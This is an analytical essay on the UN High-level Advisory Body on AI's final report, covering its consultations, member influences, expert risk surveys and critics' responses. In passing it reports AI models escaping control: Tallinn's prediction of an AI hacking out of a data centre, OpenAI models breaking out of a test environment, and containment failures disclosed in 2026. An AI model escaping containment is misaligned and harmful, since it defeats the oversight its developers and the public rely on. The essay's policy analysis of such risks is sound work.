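The 19 sessions covered 15 subjects. Peace and security had three sessions, agriculture and standards had two each, and the other 12 subjects had one each: education, intellectual property, children, faith, open-source models and the direction of technology, society, gender, data, work, the environment, health, and the rule of law. No session was dedicated to frontier safety or loss of control, though these could have come up under peace and security, standards or the direction of technology.

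That choice probably affected the text, because much of the report's detail is in boxes on the same subjects as the deep dives, including security, children, society, open and closed models, safety standards and data. Several of these boxes describe what participants discussed. Loss of control had neither a session nor a box. Gender, faith, education and agriculture had sessions but no boxes devoted to them.

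The list of subjects is evidence that safety advocates did not have strong influence, since the members heard more organised advice about farming than about loss of control. Safety advocates could have asked for a deep dive on loss of control without needing any government to agree to a treaty. Some may have asked and been turned down, or they may have felt that Britain's scientific report on advanced AI already covered the subject.

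### What each sector asked for

The members summarised the feedback on their principles by sector. The principle on human rights and international law received the strongest support from every sector, which helps explain why the final report applies human rights to all seven recommendations. The sectors' other priorities differed.

Governments wanted a clear definition of the public interest, ways for the public to participate, and international guidelines on privacy and the fair use of data. Companies stressed clear policies and the use of existing regulation to keep markets competitive and innovative. They also wanted comprehensive privacy laws and data rules that complemented those on AI. Academics considered data governance urgent and suggested better ways to involve stakeholders. International and civil society organisations asked for institutions that could respond quickly to new technology.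 They also wanted fairer competition, with no single developer able to monopolise access to training data.

The summary does not treat AI safety organisations as a separate sector, so their requests are hard to find in it. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, sent a submission on how the UN could help build scientific consensus on robust evaluations, and the Simon Institute also responded. Wiaterek (2024), in *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI*, told readers interested in effective altruism that the consultation was a "unique opportunity" to shape the UN's thinking.

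The final report includes part of what Apollo Research wanted. The scientific panel could help experts agree on how to test models, and a box on safety standards calls for evaluations of AI systems and their wider effects. But the members do not recommend making these tests mandatory. They had already put building scientific consensus first among the functions in the interim report, so the panel cannot have originated in Apollo Research's submission.

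Industry associations also responded. CCIA (2024), whose members include Google, filed comments on 28 March and noted that it had recently given similar feedback on the Global Digital Compact and on Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI. ACT | The App Association (2024) completed the form the same day, and WITSA, an international alliance of technology associations, filed joint comments with the Consumer Technology Association. Companies could therefore reach the Advisory Body without having a seat on it. A passage that matches what the industry wanted could have come from an association's submission as easily as from Manyika, Crampton or Murati.

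Some rights groups objected to the tone of the whole document. AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) welcomed the UN's initiative but accused the members of striking a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, thought the members assumed too readily in the section on opportunities that technology can solve social problems. It asked them to avoid anecdotes about beneficial uses and to abandon the idea of "AI for good".

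These groups had limited success. In a footnote to the final report, the members call for rigorous assessments of claims about AI's benefits, and elsewhere they describe AI as "not a panacea" for development. But they discuss opportunities before risks, and begin with two boxes on what AI might do for science and the economy. Rights advocates would probably have made this one of their first changes if they had controlled the text.

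Other organisations saw their own work in the interim report. DTH-Lab wrote that the recommendations of a commission on digital health, published by The Lancet and the Financial Times, were "well reflected" in it. The resemblance may be real, but many other groups had similar ideas about digital governance. Someone who looked for resemblances only in the members' publications would find many and could easily give the members too much credit.

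A match between a member's publication and the report is stronger evidence when the wording is rare, the member used it first and few other people were saying the same thing. Even then, it shows only one way the idea could have reached the text. The secretariat, another member or a submission could have introduced it, and the member might even have opposed including it.

### Google's research and Manyika's article

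Two of the clearest matches are citations. The box on science cites five works, three of them by researchers at Google DeepMind. Of those three, two describe versions of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, and the third describes the use of AI to find new materials. The box on the economy cites an article by Manyika and the economist Michael Spence in Foreign Affairs, dated 24 October 2023, the week the Advisory Body was launched.

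The citations show that the text draws on these works, but not who added them. AlphaFold would be an obvious example for almost anyone writing about AI and science, so the report would probably have included it even if Manyika had not been a member of the body. According to the box, more than two million scientists in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold's public database, and two of the system's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry a few weeks after the final report came out.

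The economic article is stronger evidence of a personal connection, because the members had many other works to choose from. Its main argument is that AI could reverse a long slowdown in productivity if businesses adopt it widely and use it well. The box similarly says that the gains will require broad adoption, productive uses and new kinds of economic activity. The article was one of several sources for the box, which also cites studies by the International Labour Organization and the International Monetary Fund, and warns that some workers will lose their jobs and that women may be at greater risk in some sectors.

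These citations suggest a subtle form of company influence. Most of the research cited in the box came from Google's laboratories, and nobody had to remove criticism of the company for that to happen. The box would give readers a favourable impression of what large companies do for science, even though its main text does not name Google. A co-chair from a university might have chosen more examples from public research. But all three papers appeared in Nature, so the authors could have arrived at the same list by looking for well-known papers in a leading journal.

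### Bremmer and financial stability

In August 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman published "The AI Power Paradox" in Foreign Affairs. They proposed a scientific body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research, and a technology stability board inspired by the Financial Stability Board. They called their approach "technoprudentialism", by analogy with the rules that protect the financial system as a whole.

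The interim report, published four months later, suggested a "techno-prudential" model for AI risks and compared it with the framework that central banks use to make finance more resilient. The unusual term and the comparison are both the same, and Bremmer was one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs. The final report drops the term but keeps both institutions as examples, praising the IPCC for building a shared understanding and the Financial Stability Board for monitoring systemic risks.

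The idea of an IPCC for AI was much older. In 2018, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, also drawing on the IPCC. Their initiative led to the Global Partnership on AI, with which several members of the Advisory Body had worked. So Bremmer is probably the best explanation for the interim report's vocabulary, but not for its scientific panel, an idea that could have come from many people.

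The article also shows why it is hard to separate members' ideas from those of companies. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the start-up Inflection AI when the article came out. In March 2024, while the Advisory Body was consulting, he joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI business. The techno-prudential idea could therefore count as an academic proposal, an industry proposal or both. The final report does not recommend the stability board, the idea's most distinctive part.

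### Data trusts and "techno-legal" arrangements

In 2017, Wendy Hall and the computer scientist Jérôme Pesenti co-chaired a review of AI for the British government, which recommended data trusts as a way for organisations to share data for AI. The final report also recommends data trusts, and the idea may have come from Hall.

The definitions differ, however. The 2017 review described data trusts mainly as repeatable agreements between organisations that hold data and those that want to use it. In the final report, trustees control access on behalf of the people and organisations that provide the data, who can set the terms while keeping their legal rights. This is closer to a 2019 proposal by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, in which groups of people would pool their rights over data and entrust them to someone with a duty to act in their interests.

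Hall may well have changed her mind as the idea developed. But other organisations, including the Global Partnership on AI, had also worked on data trusts by then, and civil society groups used the consultation to ask for fairer access to data. The 2017 review is therefore a precursor of the recommendation, but not necessarily its direct source.

The vocabulary around data trusts suggests the influence of another member, Sharad Sharma. He co-founded iSPIRT, an Indian non-profit that helped develop the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system for letting people control how others use their data. Supporters describe it as "techno-legal" because software enforces some of the legal conditions for access. The final report has a box on "data empowerment", and the members use "techno-legal" several times when describing the data framework.

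This match is more convincing than Hall's because both terms are less common in international AI policy than "data trust" and appear together in the same part of the report. But the Indian government had published the architecture as a policy proposal in 2020, and officials promoted similar ideas abroad. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador who led the secretariat, would probably have known both terms. Either Sharma or Gill might have introduced the language, and it is impossible to tell which from the final text.

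The practical effect was also limited, because the members call for templates, model contracts and further development of these tools, not for every country to adopt India's system. The data framework fits both business and rights concerns, since it would help start-ups that need data and people who want more control over their data.

### Pooled computing and a Swiss initiative

The interim report had already proposed a "distributed-CERN", so the idea did not come from the spring consultations, though they may have helped make it more practical. The final report names the International Computation and AI Network, which Switzerland launched in January 2024, as an initiative that could help start the capacity network.

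Andreas Krause teaches at ETH Zurich, one of the partners in the Swiss initiative, and could have brought it to the other members' attention. They may also have learned of it because Switzerland was a donor to the Advisory Body, or because the initiative was launched at Davos, where they held one of their consultations. Whoever suggested mentioning it, an initiative to share computing power with poorer countries was clearly relevant to the recommendation.

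### Tallinn and systems that nobody can control

Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. The members write in the final report that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution".

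Both sentences mention understanding, prediction and control, but they make different claims. The letter was about ever more powerful minds, while the members described a present limitation of AI that many researchers would accept. The members also used this limitation to argue for accountability, complaining that decision-makers can deploy systems they do not understand without answering for the results. Tallinn could have suggested the members' sentence, but so could Virginia Dignum or any other member with a background in computer science.

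The Future of Life Institute had also coordinated a joint submission on AI for the UN's Global Digital Compact, with participants including DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Brookings and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Safety advocates, companies and other policy groups were already discussing AI governance in that process, and an idea from it could have reached the Advisory Body through the secretariat even if Tallinn had never joined.

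The final report leaves out the letter's most distinctive request and does not recommend a pause, a limit on training or government intervention if companies refuse to stop. It also leaves out Bremmer's stability board, but its recommendations include the ideas about data that Sharma's organisation promoted. In this small sample, members seem to have found it easier to introduce technical language and voluntary tools than proposals that would have restricted companies or governments.

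## The two expert surveys behind the report

The members commissioned two expert surveys, one on AI's risks and the other on its benefits. The final report gives frontier risk a small place, perhaps simply because the experts the UN consulted did not consider it urgent. The survey results partly support this explanation, but they depend heavily on who answered and how the UN worded the questions.

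### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Tech Envoy's office ran the first survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 people from 68 countries responded. By nationality, 175 of them (50%) came from the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), including 72 from the United States. Another 67 came from Africa, 63 from Asia and the Pacific, 30 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 from Eastern Europe.

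Respondents rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They gave one rating for AI as a whole and one for each of 14 areas of harm. For AI as a whole, 71% were concerned or very concerned. Half said their concern had grown in the previous three months, and almost nobody said it had fallen.

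| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | WEOG average | Non-WEOG average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
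| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Environmental harm | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 |
| Harm to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

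(The main text of the final report gives two of these items different letters from its chart, so readers who check the figures should go by the wording of each item.)

The risks in the last two rows are the closest to frontier risk, and they are the only two that did not worry a majority of respondents. The item on autonomous actions covered loss of control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents, but not autonomous weapons. Only 16% of respondents were very concerned about autonomous actions, compared with 51% for information integrity.

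The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reports that one in six respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk. The published percentages imply that this was between 9 and 16 people.

### Loss of control as a rich-country worry

Respondents from outside WEOG were more worried about autonomous actions (an average of 3.28) than those from WEOG countries (2.95). This does not fit the view that loss of control is mainly a concern of rich countries. The averages for Africa (3.32), Asia and the Pacific (3.31) and Latin America and the Caribbean (3.33) were almost identical. Eastern Europe's was lower, at 2.85, but only 13 respondents came from there.

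Some of the gap may arise because non-WEOG respondents tended to give higher ratings in general, scoring the 14 harms about 0.13 points higher on average. That still leaves a difference of about 0.2 points. This explanation doesn't fit respondents from Asia and the Pacific, who were less worried than WEOG respondents about AI as a whole (3.79 against 3.93) but more worried about autonomous actions.

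A lack of technical knowledge does not seem to explain it either. Of the non-WEOG respondents, 39% reported expertise in training or developing AI, compared with 34% of those from WEOG. The two groups also had nearly the same proportion of women.

Chance is harder to rule out. If the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error on the gap would be roughly 0.27 points either way, so a gap of a third of a point is probably more than noise. But comparing two groups on 14 items may produce one gap of this size by chance, and the WEOG average was slightly higher on interactions among AI systems.

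WEOG membership is also a poor measure of whether a country is rich. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Gulf states belong to the UN's Asia-Pacific group, while Türkiye counts as WEOG. Of the 173 non-WEOG respondents, 38 lived in WEOG countries, where they may have come to share local worries. The averages for Africa and Latin America are therefore better evidence than the overall comparison, although they come from fewer people.

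Loss of control ranked 13th out of 14 among non-WEOG respondents and last among those from WEOG, so both groups found almost everything else more pressing. The result counts against the claim that people in poorer countries don't worry about loss of control, but they may still have more urgent worries. The survey also covered only experts, and a finance minister with a small budget may well want computers before safety research.

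The members made little use of this finding. A footnote in the final report cites the regional differences as a sign that the main AI initiatives neglect some regions' priorities, and gives discrimination and armed conflict as examples of neglected risks. The gaps on those two items were 0.20 and 0.17 points, roughly half the gap on autonomous actions, which an annex describes as particularly large but the main text never mentions.

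A member who wanted more attention to frontier risk had good reason to move this result into the main text. It would have helped show that African and Latin American governments had a stake in the safety talks at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and it would have countered the complaint that extreme risk distracts from what poorer countries care about. Its absence from the main text is weak evidence that safety advocates either did not shape this part of the report or did not notice how the result could support their case.

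Concern varied more by gender than by region. Women were more worried than men about each of the 14 harms, by an average of 0.35 points. The gap was widest on human rights violations (0.63) and was 0.25 on autonomous actions. If members' backgrounds affected the report through attitudes like these, the number of women on the Advisory Body may have mattered more than the number of members from each region.

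### The opportunity scan

The second survey covered AI's benefits. The Tech Envoy's office invited more than 1,000 people and received 121 responses from 38 countries between 9 and 21 August 2024, a response rate of about 12%. Nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group made up 48% of the respondents, and men about 60%. Only the 78 people who reported specific knowledge of low- or lower-middle-income countries answered questions about them.

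Respondents estimated when AI would be at least 50% likely to have a major positive impact. For progress on the SDGs, 46% expected this within three years in richer countries and 21% in poorer ones. About four in ten thought it was at least ten years away in poorer countries. The gap was larger for scientific discovery, where about 70% expected a major impact within three years in richer countries and 28% in poorer ones.

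Only 53 to 65 people answered each of the timing questions about poorer countries, so the 21% represents at most 14 people.

The wording may also have affected the answers. In another question, the office asked how much AI would contribute to individual goals over three years, without mentioning a 50% chance. Even for health and education, the goals respondents were most optimistic about, only 20–25% expected a major or transformative impact in richer countries. The members noticed a similar discrepancy in the answers on science and the economy and suggested that the mention of probability might explain it.

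The office asked only about positive effects, and the lowest possible answer was that AI would have no positive impact. About two-thirds of respondents chose that answer for reducing inequality. Some of them may have expected AI to make inequality worse, but they had no way to say so. That expectation would fit the high concern about unequal control in the first survey. The scan also can't show whether experts thought AI would do poorer countries more good than harm.

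The survey's most useful result is its ranking of 13 barriers that hold poorer countries back. Respondents rated poor infrastructure (4.46 out of 5) and lack of compute (4.44) highest, and lack of international governance and standards lowest (3.71). In the final report, the members accurately say that more than half of respondents considered infrastructure and the lack of international governance important barriers, but they leave out the order. The ranking supports the proposed fund and capacity network much better than it supports the policy dialogue or the standards exchange.

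### Who answered, and about what period

The contacts the office invited to the risk survey included people who had taken part in the deep dives. The office added more experts while the survey was open, mainly from underrepresented regions, through referrals and regional networks. For the opportunity scan it also used the networks of ITU and of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

In the final report, the members call the first sample "strong, balanced" and global. An announcement on eTrade for all's *Final Report* page calls the Pulse Check "the most comprehensive" exercise of its kind. The sample was more balanced by region than most, but that does not make it representative of AI experts. About three-quarters of the respondents reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, but only 127 of the 348 reported expertise in training or developing it. People who already had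 UN connections were more likely to be invited, and since none of the deep dives was about frontier safety, those connections probably brought in few frontier safety specialists. The members don't report how many people the office invited to the risk survey, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

Respondents with technical expertise were slightly less worried than the others about most of the harms, and their concern about AI as a whole was almost the same (3.95 against 4.00). A sample with more engineers might therefore have produced similar results, although engineers who study loss of control could differ from engineers in general.

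The 18-month window probably had a greater effect. It closed in November 2025, before the containment failures that frontier developers disclosed in 2026. Someone who thought AI might escape human control in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". So could someone worried about a slower danger, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

The question also measured expected change rather than severity. A respondent could be very concerned that disinformation would spread and still think that losing control of an advanced system would be far worse, though much less likely to happen soon. The ranking therefore shows which risks experts expected to get worse first, not which ones they thought governments should spend most on preventing.

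### Influence on the report or support for it

The risk survey ended three days before the members met in Singapore, and a timeline in draft slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI shows the final drafting after that, so the members could have used the results. In some passages they clearly did. They cite regional and gender differences in the results to argue that any shared definition of risk needs broad representation. They also suggest that the scientific panel's work include an annual survey of experts on risk to help set the agenda for the policy dialogue.

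The survey may also have contributed to the final report's softer wording on loss of control. Most of the experts were not greatly worried about autonomous actions, which would have helped anyone who wanted that change. But the advisory body had already given the subject a low priority in its choice of deep dives, most of which took place before the survey.

The seven recommendations don't follow the experts' ranking. None deals mainly with information integrity or military use, the top two concerns. The fund and the network correspond to the third concern, unequal control of AI, but both build on ideas from the interim report.

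The list of harms also limited what the members could learn. It came from their own vulnerability categories, so experts were mostly ranking concerns that the members already had. Respondents could raise other matters in free text, including in a question about which groups they feared AI would harm. Of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer, 46 mentioned the global South and 43 marginalised communities. A few answered "everyone", as a person worried about extinction naturally would, but the question was worded to prompt people to name a particular group.

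The opportunity scan gave the members figures for an argument they had already made, but it could hardly have shaped the report beyond the box that presents it. It closed ten days before the deadline in the terms of reference, and by then the members must have settled the main recommendations.

### What later surveys found

The closest later comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, as the UN survey's 18-month window was closing.

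The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would cause over five years. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% from the centralisation of power and 12.8% from false information.

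Weapons, unequal power and false information ranked high in both surveys. The surveys differed widely on frontier risk, which was at the bottom of the UN's list and near the top of this one. The categories don't match exactly, because "dangerous capabilities" includes deliberate misuse by people as well as systems that act against human wishes. The nearest equivalent to the UN's item on autonomous actions is AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. It was not among the five most severe risks, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe.

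The two surveys differed in year, time horizon, question and respondents. Region is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because 79% of the experts in the later study were from Europe or North America, and respondents from WEOG countries were the less worried group in the UN survey.

The focus on severity also explains only part of the difference. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that most concerned them, which is closer to the UN's question. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, chosen by 21.6%. The longer horizon and 18 months of technical progress probably account for much of the rest, but separating their effects would require asking the same people the same questions.

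The later study has its own bias towards alarm. Some participants nominated themselves, and experts estimated severity only for risks in their own fields, so the people rating dangerous capabilities were those who study them. The researchers acknowledge that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The two surveys also drew on overlapping groups of experts. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Jimena Viveros, both members of the Advisory Body, took part in the later one, as did Cameron Kerry of Brookings, who criticised the body's draft report.

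Other surveys also show that results depend heavily on the question asked. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers did not support the idea that researchers are preoccupied with existential danger. That agrees with the UN's result, but because respondents could name only their greatest worry, anyone who ranked extinction second could not say so.

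The results are quite different over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, assuming its capabilities advance rapidly. The UN could also have asked about longer periods. A later survey on global risks, covered in IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, extended to 2050.

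The UN survey's results depended on its choice of harms as much as on its choice of period. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a poll of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The poll was almost the same size as the UN's and looked ahead to 2035. One of the experts' main concerns was that AI companies would capture their regulators. The Tech Envoy's office had not included regulatory capture among the UN survey's 14 harms, so that survey can't show how many of its respondents shared the concern.

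## What members and outside critics say about the report

At least 13 of the Advisory Body's 39 members have discussed the body or its final report in press conferences, interviews and articles. Because there are no public minutes, these accounts are the best evidence of what the members argued about, although most of the speakers were promoting their own work. Journalists also asked members about company influence.

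### Members' accounts before the final report

The fullest account is the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*, a transcript of an event at Davos in January 2024, a month after the interim report. When a Financial Times reporter asked what the members had disagreed about, James Manyika, the co-chair from Google, named three subjects. Members from the global South tended to be optimistic about AI but worried that others would leave them out. Some members wanted to begin with long-term risks and others with present problems. Members also argued over how soon to choose particular institutions.

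Describing the group's first two months, Manyika said the argument about risk did not last long because the group "quickly got very practical". That fits a final report about "near-term opportunities and risks". But the interim report that came out of those months was plainer about loss of control than the final one, so the members softened their language after the disagreement he thought they had settled.

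On institutions, Marietje Schaake added that some colleagues wanted to "put a marker down now" because otherwise nobody would care about the report. She urged modesty, since the members had been meeting for only about six weeks. Manyika called her one of the most thoughtful voices in that debate. Schaake often warns about the risks of privately governed AI, so at least one critic of the industry supported caution about new institutions. But she was arguing for waiting in December 2023, which is different from declining to propose an agency nine months later, and she did not explain the later decision.

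Other remarks at Davos are less reliable, as the members were sitting beside Guterres, who had appointed them, and had good reason to speak generously of the process. Manyika said their only instruction was to be independent, ambitious and bold, and Guterres said he had given them no instructions about what the UN wanted. But the terms of reference required them to respect "industry prerogatives", and Guterres had set them three subjects at the launch. Manyika also thought they had held 400 meetings in just over two months, while the body's slides show more than 40 working-group meetings over the whole year. He may have been including small calls.

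Ian Bremmer told the reporters that his biggest concern was AI that learns from people's individual data, stays with them all the time and transforms human beings within a few years. The final report attributes nearly the same idea to "some Advisory Body members", presumably including Bremmer. Although he had a leading role as a rapporteur, his main concern appears in the report only as the view of some members.

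Several members took other public positions in 2024 that readers can compare with the final text. TIME's *How a New U.N. Advisory Group Wants to Transform AI Governance* describes a panel in Dubai early in the year with Carme Artigas, Amandeep Singh Gill and Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government. In March, Schaake (2024) told the commentary site Project Syndicate what she had been stressing in meetings. Around April, Jaan Tallinn discussed his priorities on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. Artigas spoke again in Geneva in August.

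| Member | Public position in 2024 | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Artigas, early in the year | Whatever the body does "must be binding" | Seven voluntary arrangements |
| Artigas, August | Monitoring should make companies accountable | No company has to accept monitoring |
| Gill | The UN should not overregulate | No new regulation |
| Thigo | The UN gives countries in the global South a chance to take part | A UN policy dialogue |
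| Schaake | Technology policy too often ignores people in the global South | A count of 118 countries outside seven major initiatives |
| Tallinn | Six kinds of control, mostly on frontier AI | None among the recommendations |

The recommendations contain ideas about including poorer countries but leave out ideas about controlling companies, even those from Artigas, a co-chair. In Dubai, she said that without binding force the work "makes no sense". In August, a Reuters journalist asked her whether any new rules would be binding, and she replied that people could decide whether to adopt the body's recommendations, according to the UN Geneva transcript. She may have meant all along that governments should make the rules binding later, or she may have changed her mind or lost the argument.

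Tallinn's list consisted of certified data centres for training frontier models, limits on how fast AI systems can run, liability laws, labels on AI output, committees with a veto, and global off switches. He suggested, for example, that AI chips could shut down unless they kept receiving a signed authorisation. He called frontier experiments "completely reckless". He predicted that the most plausible early warning would be an AI hacking its way out of the data centre where a company was training it, and two years later OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment.

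Tallinn said only "we'll see what happens there" about the Advisory Body. But he described his membership as part of a move from funding research towards more direct action, so he did hope to influence policy. The interim report had mentioned liability, one of his six priorities, but the members dropped it while he was still on the body. This is some of the best evidence against the theory that safety advocates steered the report, though it would be stronger if anyone had said whether he proposed the controls he favoured to the other members.

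### Members' accounts after publication

In a Project Syndicate article presenting the final report, co-chairs Artigas and Manyika (2024) wrote about the excluded countries, the SDGs and the need for rules that can adapt to uncertainty. The short article omitted most of what outsiders were arguing about, including loss of control, the power of large companies and a possible agency. It presented the scientific panel's special investigations as an opportunity, with new materials and neglected diseases as examples, whereas the report emphasises "the emergence of new risks".

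PetaPixel's *United Nations Wants AI to be Handled With Same Urgency* (2024) reports that Wendy Hall told The Guardian that without a global fund, poorer countries would be left behind as they were on climate change. The same article reports that Alondra Nelson had joined the Advisory Body on the recommendation of the White House and the State Department. Governments could therefore influence the membership before the discussions began.

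Nelson was hopeful about cooperation between governments but cautious about the result. She said "the devil will be in the details of implementation" in a WIRED article that Elarby (2024) reposted in *The United Nations Wants to Treat AI With the Same Urgency*. This mild reservation is one of the few that members expressed at the launch.

Vilas Dhar was much more direct about companies in a 2025 WNYC radio interview, *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*. He said that if a small set of firms held all the capacity to build AI, "the rest of us really have no chance". He wanted governments to own computing power and data, and to set red lines on autonomous weapons. He welcomed the UN's Scientific Panel as a group of experts who "aren't merely employees of large tech companies". The Advisory Body had not proposed keeping such employees off the panel, so his description reflected his own preference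 as much as the members' recommendation.

Abeba Birhane had a dispute with another part of the UN system. Hours before her keynote at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025, the organisers told her to remove material that named large technology companies or cancel her talk, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI for good, with caveats* (2025). They also objected to references to Israel and Palestine. Birhane did speak, and Digital Watch's *AI for social good* records her criticism of the "AI for Good" narrative and of corporate hypocrisy. The incident shows that organisers of UN events can be nervous about naming companies, but it is poor evidence of the Advisory Body's attitude, since the Body's report has a chart naming Google and OpenAI products.

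By February 2026, Tallinn was calling for AI companies to slow down until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe, a position still far from that of the report, which lists him as a member. At an event in New Delhi, covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he argued that the rest of the world had more people and economic power than the leading AI countries and could make governance possible if it understood the danger.

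These accounts do not include Nighat Dad, a digital rights advocate; Virginia Dignum, a prominent AI ethicist; Yi Zeng, who signed the extinction statement; or Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's member. All four could say more about the arguments that interest critics most, and they may have discussed the report elsewhere. Of the three members from frontier developers, only Manyika took questions at these events.

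Press coverage adds little. Most journalists reported on launches and panels, where the speakers had a common message, and some overstated the body's power. TIME described Artigas as a co-chair of the group "in charge of drafting the U.N.'s AI rules", though the group could only advise. The day before the report was published, Bremmer's company, GZERO Media, called AI "an existential threat", which is stronger than anything the members wrote as a group. Its article on the recommendations, *The UN unveils plan for AI*, disclosed his role but mentioned no disagreements.

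Statements that were awkward for the speaker deserve more weight than the general praise. Manyika said at Davos that companies' voluntary commitments were "not enough", though he works for a company that makes them. Artigas's demand for binding rules is also awkward, given what she later signed. Still, no member describes losing an argument or names a colleague who blocked a proposal.

### Company executives as advisers

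The simplest criticism is that executives should not help to write advice on governing their own industry. At the August press conference, a journalist from the UN Brief asked whether technology companies had too much say in the Advisory Body. Artigas disagreed and pointed to the strong presence of academics and non-governmental organisations. She said a co-chair sometimes had to referee, which had not been easy. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a lecturer in Senegal, answered that a body meant to include everyone also needed the companies' point of view.

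Ndiaye had little obvious reason to protect Google or Microsoft, which makes his answer more credible. There is also a practical argument for including companies. As Artigas pointed out, they do much of the research on AI and don't have to publish it, so a group without them would know less. But the Advisory Body consulted hundreds of experts without making them members, so the need for information is a stronger reason to consult executives than to make one of them co-chair.

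In a briefing before the body's launch, a senior UN official told reporters that "impartiality will come about organically" when people with different interests meet, according to Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*. The official also said that the Tech Envoy's office had selected the members, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. That gives the secretariat a larger part in the selection than the terms of reference suggest.

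The problem with this theory is that people with opposing interests may settle on whatever requires little sacrifice from any of them. The final report looks much like a compromise in which rights advocates get criticism of companies, companies get no new duties, and governments keep their freedom to act.

The theory also depends on knowing what the interests are. On Manifold, Tallinn named DeepMind and Anthropic as the notable investments in his portfolio and said he invests partly to have a voice in AI companies and to displace investors who do not care about safety. Google had bought DeepMind ten years earlier, so he was speaking loosely, and his remark does not prove that he held Anthropic shares while he advised the UN. A public declaration of interests would have shown whether he did.

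The UN seems to have changed little since then. In a 2026 article on the Scientific Panel's first report, Tech Policy Press complained that the panel names its donors but not how much each gave, and does not explain clearly how it manages their influence or its members' interests. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and all but Spain had also supported the Advisory Body.

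### Frontier risk and binding limits

The final report is far too mild for people who fear superintelligence. Dhar's radio interview included a clip of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued that a future where people stay happy, healthy and free is a "narrow target", and that nobody knows how to point AI systems at it. He was not discussing the UN, but if he is right, a report that proposes a fund and a policy dialogue does not address the main problem.

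Dhar accepted that the threat was real enough to study. He replied that the wrong choices about governance today could let AI get out of control, while good ones would help people thrive. This is a reasonable case for starting to govern AI, but it leaves unclear how the rules he went on to recommend, on consent and surveillance, would restrain a system that its own developers could not steer.

Eileen Donahoe, a former US envoy for digital freedom, made the less drastic criticism at the New Delhi event that existing ways of managing AI risk were poorly matched to its size, fragmented between jurisdictions or "insufficiently binding" on developers and others. She was talking about AI governance in general, but her last point applies to all seven of the Advisory Body's recommendations. Campaigners were no longer the only people calling for a slowdown, as Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD,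 a group of mostly rich countries, said at the same event that "occasionally we should slow down", and even pause to test systems.

At the launch of the final report, Gill responded to the call for an agency by saying that the world did not need one for now but might later, and that the Advisory Body wanted someone to study the possibility (ABC News, *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*). The better reply is that governments would have rejected anything stronger. In February 2026 the United States voted against even the Scientific Panel, which cannot bind anyone (Euronews, 2026). Many of the leading frontier AI developers are based in the United States, so inspectors could do little without its cooperation.

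The United States cast that vote under a different president, however, and the members could not have known in September 2024 how it would go. It supports their judgement of what was feasible, but it does not refute the complaint that they should have said what they thought was necessary.

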